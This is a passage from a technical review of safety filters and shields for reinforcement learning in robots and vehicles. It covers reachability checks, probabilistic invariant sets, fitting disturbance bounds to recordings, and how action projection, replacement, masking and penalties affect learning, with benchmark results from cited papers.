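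*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for four-legged robots that play a touchdown game. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The critic and fallback policy train against a simulated opponent that tries to cause these failures, so the opponent acts as the disturbance w. The filter searches for the nearest action that the critic accepts and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

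The robots played 90.0% of simulated games without a violation and won 76.5%. Against a human, a real robot stayed safe in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. Wu and colleagues also added the filter to four policies trained without it, which raised the policies' safe rates in the same simulated game by 3 to 22 percentage points. In a second game with an attacker and a defender, one of the four did not improve.

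Wu and colleagues also prove that filtering need not make a player exploitable by opponents who play safely too. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which keeps the robot in its maximal robust control invariant set whatever the opponent does. With such a filter, a game that starts inside the set would have no violations. In the games with violations, either the learned filter made a mistake or the game began in a state from which the opponent could force a violation. Nobody can tell which without knowing the exact set.

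### Verifying the critic after training

Li and colleagues recover the full guarantee for small systems by proving the two conditions for a trained critic. A network built from piecewise linear units can be written as a set of equations with yes-or-no variables, one for each unit that could be on or off. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a state and action that the critic accepts even though the state is unsafe or the next state has no acceptable action. For the second condition, the solver tests only the action that a trained policy would choose in the next state, since one acceptable action is enough. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the conditions hold everywhere in the region.

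The unverified critics failed this test in all four tasks. Each marked part of a hazard as safe, even though the systems were as simple as a point mass or a two-joint arm. This supports the proof side's view that errors in learned critics are common.

Repairing the errors can also shrink the safe set until nothing is left, because the method lowers the critic's value at each counterexample and then searches again. An empty set meets both conditions, since a filter that rejects every action never accepts an unsafe one. The table shows this problem for an ordinary network and for Li and colleagues' design, which computes state and action features separately and then multiplies them.

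| Task | Ordinary network: set size after fine-tuning | After verification | New network: set size after fine-tuning | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| Point mass in a plane | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

The new network's guarantee is hard and has no time limit, but it holds only for a known, deterministic model without disturbances, and the system must start with an action that the critic accepts. The filter runs without a model, but the proof requires one, so the method cannot yet help with a bag of sweets. The critics had only 3 to 6 inputs, counting states and actions together, and grids and zonotopes can already handle systems of that size.

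### A forward check that holds with a known probability

When no reliable model exists, data can support a weaker guarantee. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) give a probabilistic version of the forward reachability check in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a network to predict the system's motion under a fixed policy, then measure the network's errors on 1,000 new trajectories. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn these errors into a margin around each predicted state.

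In the simplest version, each of n trajectories gets one score, its largest prediction error. The scores are sorted from smallest to largest, and for 90% coverage the margin is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The score of a new trajectory drawn in the same way is equally likely to fall anywhere in this order, so its errors stay within the margin with at least 90% probability. This requires no assumption about the dynamics, which may be random.

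Ma and colleagues then test M new starting states. A start passes if the predicted states, enlarged by the margin, avoid all unsafe states for K steps. If a fraction p of the starts pass, their theorem gives the probability of staying safe for K steps as at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2M)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the allowed rate of prediction failures and δ covers the luck of the draw in choosing the test starts. With their settings of α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and M = 2,000, the bound is 0.83 even if every start passes. For a cart balancing a pole, their policy had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five other methods had one beyond 20 steps.

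A bound that permits a failure in one run out of six is much weaker than what advocates of a full proof require. It also holds only if the starts are drawn from the same distribution, the policy no longer changes and the sensors measure the full state. The theorem assumes 90% coverage for each individual start, but conformal prediction normally provides it only on average over all starts.

For a fixed policy, counting failures can give a much tighter bound. Two violations in 4,096 independent walks put the humanoid's violation rate in simulation below about 0.16% with 95% confidence, provided that these walks were not used to select the policy. Unlike a count, conformal reachability also predicts where the system will be from each start, and so identifies the starts that fail the check.

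### An invariant set that holds with a known probability

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, give a probabilistic guarantee for the invariant set. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

To find such a set, they start with all states that break no rule and call this candidate set Ω. They then work backwards from the last step. For states in Ω, let p_N(s) = 1 and

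p_j(s) = max over a of the expected value of p_{j+1}(s′).

Outside Ω, p_j is 0. p₀(s) is the highest achievable probability of staying in Ω for N steps. The algorithm removes every state where p₀ is below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation until no more states are removed. This adapts the classical method of removing states in rounds by using probabilities instead of certainties.

The expected values depend on unknown dynamics, so Hashimoto and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process. In this model, the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The expected value of p_{j+1} is then a weighted sum of the same features, so ordinary regression can estimate it from recorded transitions. The algorithm subtracts a margin that is larger where data are scarce, so that with high probability it never overestimates safety.

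Data used to select a set cannot also certify it, because the search may have fitted chance patterns in the data. The method therefore collects fresh data and repeats the calculation on the finished set. If the set passes, it has the stated property with confidence of at least η, which the designer chooses.

The conditions are demanding. The designer must know the right features, the agent must have finitely many actions, and learning must start from a set already known to be safe. If the state is continuous, the calculation runs on a lattice of points, which makes it as impractical for a humanoid robot as a grid-based method.

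The guaranteed probability also falls over time. Hashimoto and colleagues write their learning algorithms for N = 1. With ε = 0.01, each step keeps the system in the set with a probability of at least 99%, but over 100 steps the guarantee falls to 37%. A larger N gives a stronger guarantee but restricts the agent, because the certificate for an action at one stage assumes a suitable action at the next. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the N-step guarantee may not hold if the agent picks freely among the certified actions at every stage, whereas a hard invariant set allows that freedom.

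## Whether the model covers the real system

Both checks prove safety for a model, s′ = g(s, a, w). The proof applies to a real machine only if, for every step the machine takes, some admissible w makes the model produce the same step. The model can be much simpler than the machine. Krasowski and colleagues accept any abstraction that covers all safety-relevant behaviour and whose uncertainty includes both random effects and gaps in knowledge.

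### How a certified action can still fail

The disturbance bounds must contain all model error. The filter gave no warning on the wet road in the earlier example because it checks predicted states against I or X but never compares them with the vehicle's actual states.

The filter must also allow for measurement error. Suppose the sensors measure the undisturbed vehicle as 10 m from the line and moving at 8 m/s, so the filter accepts braking at 1.88 m/s². If the true speed is 8.2 m/s, half a second later the vehicle is 6.13 m away at 7.26 m/s and needs 6.59 m to stop under full braking, so it crosses the line at 1.9 m/s. A correct check starts from every state consistent with the measurement and looks for one action that is safe in all of them.

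Computing time causes a similar error. If the filter takes 0.1 s to check an action and the vehicle coasts meanwhile, the vehicle ends up 0.8 m closer to the wall than in the state the filter checked. If the filter certified the action with no margin, the vehicle then has 0.8 m less than it needs to stop.

A less obvious mistake is to treat the disturbance w as constant between two decisions. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) proves that for linear systems this gives a set contained in the true reachable set, so it can be too small. For example, suppose a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² acts on a vehicle for half a second. A constant disturbance w changes the speed by 0.5w and the distance by 0.125w, so it cannot shift the vehicle without also changing its final speed. But a gust that pushes forwards at full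 strength for a quarter of a second and then backwards for equally long shifts the vehicle by 3.1 cm and leaves its final speed unchanged.

The error does not affect the vehicle in front of the wall, because a constant forward push is the worst case for both its distance and its speed. The error can matter in a system that oscillates, because the worst disturbance changes direction with the motion. The lane departures under model predictive shielding may also have come from motion between decisions that the simulation missed.

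### Fitting the uncertainty to recordings

Engineers can test a model against recordings of the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) defines a test case as a starting state and a sequence of actions. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step of every test case, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. Safety results carry over from the model to the system exactly when this condition holds.

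An optimiser finds such a model by choosing the uncertainty that makes the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every recorded measurement inside them. Liu and colleagues show that this problem is a linear program when the model is linear and its disturbance set is a zonotope with fixed generator directions.

If the sensors measure the full state and the disturbance simply adds to the next state, each recorded step gives a residual

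r = s′ − g(s, a, 0),

and the disturbance set must contain all the residuals. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) fits disturbance sets in this way for a cart with a pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. The quadrotor experiences ground effect, a change in lift close to the floor, and the fit attributed it almost entirely to vertical speed, as it should. The error bounds of the F1TENTH race car came from the same idea.

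The choice of reachability algorithm matters too. A loose enclosure may contain a measurement that the model could never produce and that a tighter algorithm would exclude. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the later safety check to use the same algorithm or a more conservative one.

A finite number of recordings can confirm that the model conforms to the real system only for those recordings. Suppose an engineer runs six tests of full braking at 4 m/s². In half a second the vehicle should lose 2 m/s, but it loses 1.95, 2.02, 1.90, 1.98, 1.85 and 1.93 m/s. The corresponding disturbances, measured as shortfalls in deceleration, are 0.10, −0.04, 0.20, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.14 m/s². The smallest interval containing them runs from −0.04 to 0.30, so the engineer assumes that full braking always achieves at least 3.7 m/s². The robust set is then d ≥ v²/7.4, which requires 8.65 m at 8 m/s.

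Later, the vehicle is exactly at this limit and brakes fully, but on wet leaves the disturbance is 0.80 m/s². After half a second it is 5.05 m from the line at 6.4 m/s. Even if the brakes now achieve their full 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 5.12 m to stop, so it crosses the line at about 0.8 m/s. The new measurement shows that the bound was wrong, but by then no action can prevent the violation.

If disturbances are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability that the next one exceeds the largest of n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). This is one in seven after six tests and about one in 10,000 after 10,000 tests, but a controller that acts ten times per second makes 10,000 decisions in about 17 minutes. The real probability can be higher, because tests on dry days don't measure the effect of wet leaves.

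### Updating the bounds during operation

Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, start from recordings and widen the disturbance bounds whenever a new measurement contradicts them. They fit a linear model and its disturbance set together. In the simplest version, a linear program chooses matrices A and B, a centre c and half-widths g so that the sum of the half-widths is as small as possible and

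|s′ − As − Ba − c| ≤ g

holds for every recorded step and every state variable.

A common alternative is to fit A and B by least squares and then enclose the remaining errors in a disturbance set. In an example with two state variables, the volume of this set fluctuated as more data arrived and sometimes exceeded the true volume. With the joint fit, the volume rose steadily towards the true value from below. The joint fit minimises the size of the set subject to conditions that the true model also satisfies, so with finite data the set is usually too small.

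Gruber and Althoff use this model to compute a safe set and a backup controller, much as in their earlier work on linear systems. The filter tests the agent's proposed next action while the current one is running, so it has a full sampling period to compute. It predicts two steps ahead, allowing for a disturbance in each, and changes the proposed action as little as possible to keep all predicted states in the safe set. If the optimiser finds no solution in time, the backup controller takes over. Computing its action takes only a few matrix operations, because the last successful optimisation supplied the necessary quantities.

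When a measured disturbance falls outside the bounds, the program widens them just enough to include it, keeps A and B, and recomputes the safe set and the backup controller. Until it finishes, the old backup controller runs without a formal guarantee. Gruber and Althoff tested this on four simulated systems. One was a mass on a spring with no disturbance, for which the fit recovered the exact model and no updates were necessary. The others each ran for 100,000 steps:

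| Simulated system | State variables | Initial optimisation of the safe set | Updates | Average time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 3 | not reported | 38 | 57 ms |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 19 s | not reported | 145 ms |
| Quadrotor near hover | 12 | 40 min | 20 | 1.01 s |

For the two quadrotors, the updates were faster than the initial computation because the program only rescaled the original solution. All three controllers act every 100 ms, and only the smallest system's update finishes within that time. The quadrotor with 12 state variables flies for about ten steps without a guarantee each time the real system behaves in a way the model doesn't cover.

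The smallest system's 38 updates are close to the number expected by chance. It had 100 training samples and six bounds, an upper and a lower one for each variable. Independent disturbances should then exceed a bound about 6 × ln(1,001) ≈ 41 times in 100,000 steps. Most updates came early, though every tenfold increase in running time adds about 14 more. The later updates were small because the simulated disturbances never exceeded 0.04, but a real machine may have no such limit.

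A filter that predicts over a horizon can use the wider bounds in its next prediction. It must still check that the terminal set T and its controller can withstand the larger disturbances, but T is usually much smaller than a full safe set.

### Reachable sets and invariant sets from data

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that fits a new linear model to 500 recorded steps at each predicted state, instead of using a fixed model. To enclose the next states, the filter adds the noise set, the fitting errors on the recorded steps and an allowance for the gaps between recordings. In each dimension this allowance is Lδ/2, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the dynamics can change and δ is an upper bound on the distance from any state and action to the nearest recording. If a reachable set overlaps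 an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan until it is safe and ends at a standstill.

The proof holds only if the noise set is known, the values of L and δ are valid, the robot can brake to a stop, and the obstacles are static and the robot senses them immediately and without error. It does not cover measurement noise or motion between time steps.

L and δ are hard to bound. Selim and colleagues estimate L from the recordings, which may not include the region where the dynamics change fastest. δ is rarely small. If 500 points cover four variables, each scaled from 0 to 1, some combination of values must be at least 0.14 from every point. Selim and colleagues used 500 steps because this was enough in their tests, and they leave a formal analysis to future work.

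In simulation, Selim and colleagues' filter prevented all collisions for a wheeled robot, a quadrotor, a point mass and a hexarotor in wind. Without a filter, the agents collided in 11% to 63% of episodes. On the hexarotor, *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard*, a filter with its own safety proof, allowed collisions in 2% of episodes. Selim and colleagues don't explain these collisions, but a tracking-error bound that didn't cover the wind could have caused them. They had recorded the data for their own filter in the wind.

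Another approach is set-membership identification, which keeps every model that could have produced the data. For example, let s′ = θs + w, where θ is unknown and w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the system moves from 1 to 1.45, θ must lie between 1.35 and 1.55. If it later moves from 2 to 3.05, θ must lie between 1.475 and 1.575. Only values from 1.475 to 1.55 satisfy both conditions.

If w can actually reach 0.2, the true θ could be 1.43, which the calculation has ruled out. Some values of θ still fit the data, so the mistake doesn't show. More data might eventually rule out every value, which would reveal the mistake. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work on real robot arms often ended with no possible model, and researchers had to widen the assumed bounds by hand.

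*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) applies set membership to the forward check. Its filter predicts with all linear models that fit the data and searches for the safe plan whose first action is closest to the agent's. The proof assumes a linear system and known bounds on disturbances and measurement noise. In simulation, the filter prevented all collisions for a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, while the unfiltered agents collided in 17% and 22% of episodes. The wheeled robot's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, which no linear model reproduces exactly. The proof therefore covers that experiment only if the noise bounds are wide enough to include the resulting error.

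*Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2025) uses set membership to compute an invariant set. The designer must know a bound on the noise and which functions appear in the dynamics, and the data must be rich enough to limit every unknown coefficient. The possible coefficients then form a polytope. Kiani and Lagoa prove that the designer only needs to test the corners of the candidate set with the models at the corners of this polytope.

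The paper's only example is a simulated system with two state variables and eight unknown coefficients. From 30 recorded steps, the program found 667 corner models in 1.3 seconds, but this number can grow exponentially with the number of coefficients. The printed algorithm is also flawed because it optimises the action separately for each model, whereas the theorem requires one action at each corner of the set that works for all models. In a real system, the correct model is unknown, so the controller can't choose its action based on it. Testing all the models in one optimisation would fix this, though the resulting set might be smaller.

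Each of these methods relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Statistical models do too, and Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian regression becomes overconfident when its basis functions are wrong.

### What wider bounds cost

An engineer can prepare for unseen disturbances by multiplying the fitted bounds by a safety factor. Gruber and Althoff object that it is unclear how to choose a factor that keeps the system safe indefinitely without making the filter far too cautious.

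In the earlier system s′ = 1.5s + a + w, with actions between −1 and 1, assuming a larger bound on the disturbance shrinks the largest invariant interval. If w lies between −W and W, the interval from −r to r can be invariant only if r is at most 2(1 − W). The value of r must also be at least W, because the disturbance alone can push the system from 0 to W.

| Disturbance bound W | Largest r |
|---|---|
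| 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.67 | no invariant set |

The control invariant set still extends about 0.67 on either side of zero when W is two thirds, but it is empty for any larger W. If the engineer's bound is 0.5, a safety factor of 1.4 raises W to 0.7, and the filter can't certify any action.

In *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets*, Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon (2023) start from the constraints on a stable linear system and look for the largest disturbance set it can tolerate. For example, with the fixed feedback a = −s, deviations in the system above can reach 2W, so the actuator limits allow a W of at most 0.5. An engineer could compare such a limit with the recorded residuals to see how much larger a disturbance the proof could still cover.

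A better model reduces the need for wide bounds. Liu and colleagues fitted six models of different complexity to a real six-joint robot arm. The arm's sensors measure only joint angles, so a velocity observer estimates the speeds. Its commands also arrive with a delay. When the model included both the observer and the delay, the reachable sets needed to contain the recordings were 10 to 16 times smaller, measured by their side lengths summed over time. In a simulated example in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026), the basic data-driven reachable set after four steps had 16 times the area of the set computed from the true model.

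### Tests on real machines

A model that contains all its recordings can still be wrong once the controller changes. Liu and colleagues often found that their design program, when given an overly simple model, chose controllers that would destabilise the arm, partly because the recorded motions had not excited the relevant dynamics. They therefore run the arm with each new controller, add the new recordings and refit the model, repeating this until the model already contains the new recordings. The same problem can arise whenever a reinforcement learning agent's policy changes, because the agent may reach states and choose actions that the recordings do not cover.

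At least five hardware tests of model-based filters or reachability predictions date from 2025 and 2026. They used an electric motor, two small quadrotors, a robot dog and a small car. Knoedler and colleagues' quadrotor collided only when its filter ignored disturbances, and the theorem behind the robot dog's filter covers only a simplified model of the robot.

These tests were too small to show that the failure rate is low. The quadrotor's six successful flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 39%. A machine can also avoid a collision by luck even when its model is wrong, so checking whether the real states stay inside the predicted sets is more informative.

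*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* reports such a check on a one-tenth-scale car. The researchers fitted the model and the disturbance set to 261 steps, about 26 seconds of driving, and tested the predictions on a separate run. For target probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, the predicted sets contained 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the measurements. The paper concludes that the guarantee held on real data, but the last figure is below its target, and a hard guarantee would allow no misses at all. The percentages are consistent with a run of only 56 measurements, with two misses at the 90% target and one at each of the others. That would be too few measurements to distinguish 98% from 99%.

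## What the safety check does to learning

An agent learns from what happens after each action it proposes, so a filter that changes actions also changes what the agent learns. Researchers disagree about when to add the filter. Bastani's shield works with an already trained policy, and Kochdumper and colleagues trained the agent for their small race car without the filter, then added it on the real course. Others train the agent with the filter from the first step.

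Adding the filter after training is convenient in simulation, where crashes do no damage and training runs faster without a check at every step. Krasowski and colleagues also note that an unfiltered agent sometimes learns more about the dynamics by trying unsafe actions. On a real machine, the filter has to be in place from the start. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) also argue for training with the filter because an agent trained without it may repeatedly try to cross a limit, which causes chattering.

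### Whether a filter limits what an agent can achieve

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run, although many researchers expect filters to do so. Let F(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The filter is perfect if F(s, a) always keeps the system in the maximal control invariant set, and if F(s, a) = a whenever a already does so.

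The filter turns any policy into a safe one and leaves safe policies unchanged. An agent behind the filter can therefore produce exactly the behaviours that safe policies produce, so its best achievable reward equals that of the best safe policy. The filtered system also has fixed rules, like any other system an agent might learn to control, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind converges here too.

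Oh and colleagues trained agents with a safety filter on simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. These agents broke no safety rules during training and ended with at least as much reward as agents trained without a filter.

The theorem requires the same filter in training and in operation, and it doesn't cover how long training takes. Its hardest condition to meet is that the filter uses the maximal control invariant set, which nobody can compute for most systems. A real filter rejects some safe actions, so the argument shows only that the agent can match the best policy the filter allows.

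### Which actions the agent gets to try

Take the undisturbed vehicle 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s again. It can choose accelerations from −4 to +2 m/s², and the filter certifies those from −4 to about −1.88. An untrained agent that proposes every acceleration with equal probability will fail the check about 65% of the time. What it experiences then depends on the type of intervention:

- Projection turns every failed proposal into −1.88, so the vehicle executes this one action 65% of the time and rarely tries anything close to full braking.
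- Replacement with a failsafe controller that brakes fully makes −4 the most common action.
- Replacement with a random certified action spreads the failed proposals evenly over the range from −4 to −1.88.
- Masking with a linear map squeezes all proposals into the certified range and keeps their order.

Random replacement encourages exploration even late in training, when the agent should be using what it has learned. Masking leaves the agent's own exploration strategy intact, according to Krasowski and colleagues.

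Projection also affects the next decision. After braking at 1.88 m/s², the vehicle is 6.23 m from the wall at 7.06 m/s and needs all of that distance to stop, so the filter certifies only full braking. A random replacement would brake at 2.94 m/s² on average. Braking at that rate would leave the vehicle about 1 m to spare, and the filter would certify all accelerations from −4 to −2.59 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of certified actions to almost nothing.

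### Four ways to record a corrected action

When the filter changes an action, the designer has to decide which action to record for learning. Suppose the agent proposes +2, the filter executes −1.88, and the vehicle receives the reward r. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| Name | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +2 | r |
| Adaption penalty | +2 | r minus a penalty |
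| Safe action | −1.88 | r |
| Both | two records: +2 and −1.88 | r minus a penalty for +2, r for −1.88 |

In the naive record, the filter is part of the environment, so proposing +2 slows the vehicle down. The safe action record describes the physics correctly, but it contains an action, −1.88, that the agent's policy did not choose. This is a problem for on-policy algorithms, which assume the recorded actions come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen in other ways.

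### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the interventions and the records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. For each task, all methods used the same control invariant set, computed with the zonotope method of Schäfer and colleagues, so differences in reward could not come from different safe sets. The comparison covered five algorithm variants, each trained with ten random seeds. TD3 and SAC used continuous actions, DQN used discrete ones, and PPO, the only on-policy algorithm, had a variant for each.

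The filtered agents never left the safe set, while the unfiltered agents broke the limits during training, even after their rewards had levelled off. The filtered agents also learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, partly because they had fewer actions to choose from.

On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Penalising interventions helped both methods, and the penalised agents outperformed the average unfiltered agent. Recording the safe action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because a replacement action can be very different from anything the policy would choose.

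Averages over five variants hide large differences. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection and the safe action record needed corrections in 76% of steps after training. It needed almost none with any of the other three records, and TD3 needed almost none with any of the four.

Both tasks are small, with two and six state variables. Krasowski and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real machines, because engineers often verify a simplified model with few variables. They did not test this, and they call for comparisons on more complex tasks. The tasks also suit a filter unusually well, because each safe set surrounds the position that the agent should hold, so an agent that does its job well stays away from the limits. The masking result is the least general, since their mask only works if the certified actions form a box with the same centre as the full action range. For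 the vehicle at 10 m, the centre of the full range is −1 m/s², which is not a safe action.

### Why unsafe actions all look the same

With the naive record, projection did much worse than replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* attributes such problems to what it calls action aliasing. For the vehicle, every proposal between −1.88 and +2 leads to the same executed action, next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from this experience that −1 is nearly right and +2 is badly wrong.

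The effect on training depends on where the designer puts the filter. For example, suppose executing action a has value −(a + 2.5)², so the best action is to brake at 2.5 m/s², and the agent currently proposes +1.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions. Every proposal from −1.88 to +2 has the same value, about −0.38. An algorithm like TD3 improves the policy by following the critic's slope, which is zero here, so the proposal stays at +1. In practice a critic is never exact, and its errors can give the flat region a slope that happens to help.

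If the filter is part of the policy, the critic learns the value of executed actions. At −1.88 the critic's slope is about −1.24, which correctly favours harder braking. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies this slope by the derivative of the projection, which measures how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. For proposals between −1.88 and +2 this derivative is zero, so the proposal again stays at +1. Errors in the critic cannot move it either, because the algorithm also multiplies them by zero.

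With several action variables, the derivative becomes a matrix, the Jacobian. Suppose the only limit is a₁ ≤ 1 and the agent proposes (3, 0.5). The filter executes (1, 0.5), and the Jacobian is

( 0 0 )
( 0 1 ).

The agent can still improve a₂ but gets no information about a₁. Such a matrix is rank-deficient, so it loses at least one direction, and it can lose both at a corner where two limits meet.

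Random replacement also hides the differences between unsafe proposals, since all of them lead to the same random draw. It may have done better in the benchmark because the agent sees what happens when it takes random actions inside the certified range. In the example, an unsafe proposal is also worth less under random replacement, about −0.57 on average, so a good safe action stands out more.

The placement of the filter matters only for some algorithms. The paper proves that the best achievable reward is the same for both placements. For algorithms such as A2C, which use random policies and learn only the value of states, the individual updates are also identical.

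Aliasing is harder to avoid when the algorithm differentiates through the simulator to find how an action changes the total reward. This approach often needs less experience than learning from samples, but its gradients have to pass through the filter. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents the first safeguard for this approach. It modifies the mappings and gradient formulas of existing differentiable safeguards and tests the modified versions on three control tasks.

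Masking with a one-to-one map avoids aliasing because different proposals lead to different actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* extends continuous masks from boxes to more general shapes and demonstrates them on four benchmark tasks. Such a mask could handle the vehicle's off-centre range, provided the filter can compute the certified set in every state.

### Penalties and their side effects

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w(a − ã)², where ã is the executed action and w is a weight. When the agent proposes +1, the slope of this penalty pulls it towards −1.88.

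*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares three ways to apply the penalty. When the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. When the filter is part of the policy, the designer can either add the penalty directly to the policy's training loss or train a second critic to predict the total of all future penalties.

The penalty in the training loss depends only on the current correction, so it has no effect once the proposal reaches −1.88 m/s². The second critic, like a penalty in the reward, also accounts for later corrections. As shown above, braking at 1.88 m/s² leaves only full braking at the next step, and any other proposal there would incur a further penalty. That later penalty gives the agent a reason to brake harder now.

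The researchers tested TD3 on four tasks, with seven training runs each. The tasks involved a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot that must get around three obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives average returns, where values closer to zero are better. For the remedies, it shows the return with the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty in reward | Filter in policy | With penalty in loss | With penalty critic |
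|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Robot among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and some training runs did not converge. With a remedy, it did as well or better. The penalty critic did best where good actions lie well inside the safe range. For the robot among obstacles, the best actions lie close to the limits of that range, and the simpler penalty in the loss was enough.

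Choosing the best weight after testing favours the remedies, and the results varied widely between runs. Differentiating through the projection also made training about 4 to 13 times slower.

In theory, a penalty on corrections doesn't have to reduce the reward, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the corrected action itself, which has the same effect. In practice, training often fails to find this solution. On the pendulum, raising the penalty's weight in the reward from 0.1 to 2 reduced the return from −13.2 to −45.5. In the building, the same penalty cut the number of corrections from 17 per episode to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −20.9. Fewer interventions therefore don't always go together with more reward, although Krasowski and colleagues found that they often did. With A2C, a weight of 1 even increased the corrections on the obstacle task from 57 to 100 per episode.

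### Reducing interventions without a penalty

Interventions can be undesirable in themselves. A robot arm that brakes hard wears out its joints, startles the person beside it, and needs time to get moving again. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) first tried giving the agent a fixed penalty for each intervention in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed the task much worse.

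Their alternative adds a check before each of the agent's actions. They start from the shield of Thumm and Althoff, which checks only one short step followed by a stop, so it can accept the beginning of an action and then brake halfway through. The additional check covers the whole action followed by a stop. If it fails, proactive replacement tries random alternatives until one passes, while proactive projection looks for the farthest point the robot can reach on a straight line towards its intended destination without a possible collision. The original shield stays active, so a failed search does not endanger anyone.

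In a simulated task with a robot arm beside a person, the shield intervened in 2.5% of the agent's steps when used alone. Replacement and projection each cut this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. An agent trained to keep interventions below a limit failed to learn the task well, even after extensive tuning.

In the navigation tasks, projection again reduced interventions sharply, but random replacement often found no action that passed the safety check. The shield in these tasks used the exact position of every obstacle, whereas the agent had only distance sensors. With only the agent's sensors, the shield would have had to allow for hidden obstacles and would probably have intervened more often.

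### Training with the filter or adding it later

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to training for a small Crazyflie quadrotor. They filtered the agent's actions, penalised the squared size of each correction, and started every episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. They found each starting state by drawing random states until the filter's optimisation succeeded on one. The filtering and safe starts together rule out violations during training if the filter's model is correct, but the penalty alone does not.

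They report that these changes made learning more efficient, improved final performance with the filter and reduced chattering. On the real quadrotor, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was switched on. A policy trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path. Yun and colleagues also got lower errors by training through the projection layer than by adding it afterwards.

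Retraining is not always possible, for example when the surroundings change after the agent has started work. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes an agent that adapts to the shield during operation. The agent moves on a small grid and has learned a value for every action in every cell, and a model of what each action does. If its plan fails the safety check within the next N steps, the program copies the values for the nearby cells. It then simulates many moves with the shield active, updates the copy and chooses the next action from it. A separate fallback controller guarantees safety, so N affects only how well the agent performs.

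The agent trained without obstacles in its path and was then tested on two changed versions of the grid. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. Without a shield, the agent collided in both tests.

| Shield | Blocked route: path length relative to shortest | Time per step | Gate: path length relative to shortest | Time per step |
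|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before unsafe actions | never arrived | – | 1.00 | 0.75 s |
| Predictive, N = 0 | never arrived | – | 1.07 | 0.86 s |
| Predictive, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 s | 1.06 | 0.94 s |
| Predictive, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.76 s | 1.05 | 0.97 s |

The simple shield kept the agent safe but left it standing in front of the new obstacles forever. It did best at the gate only because waiting was the right choice there. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way around the obstacles. A second extra step shortened the path only slightly and increased computing time by half.

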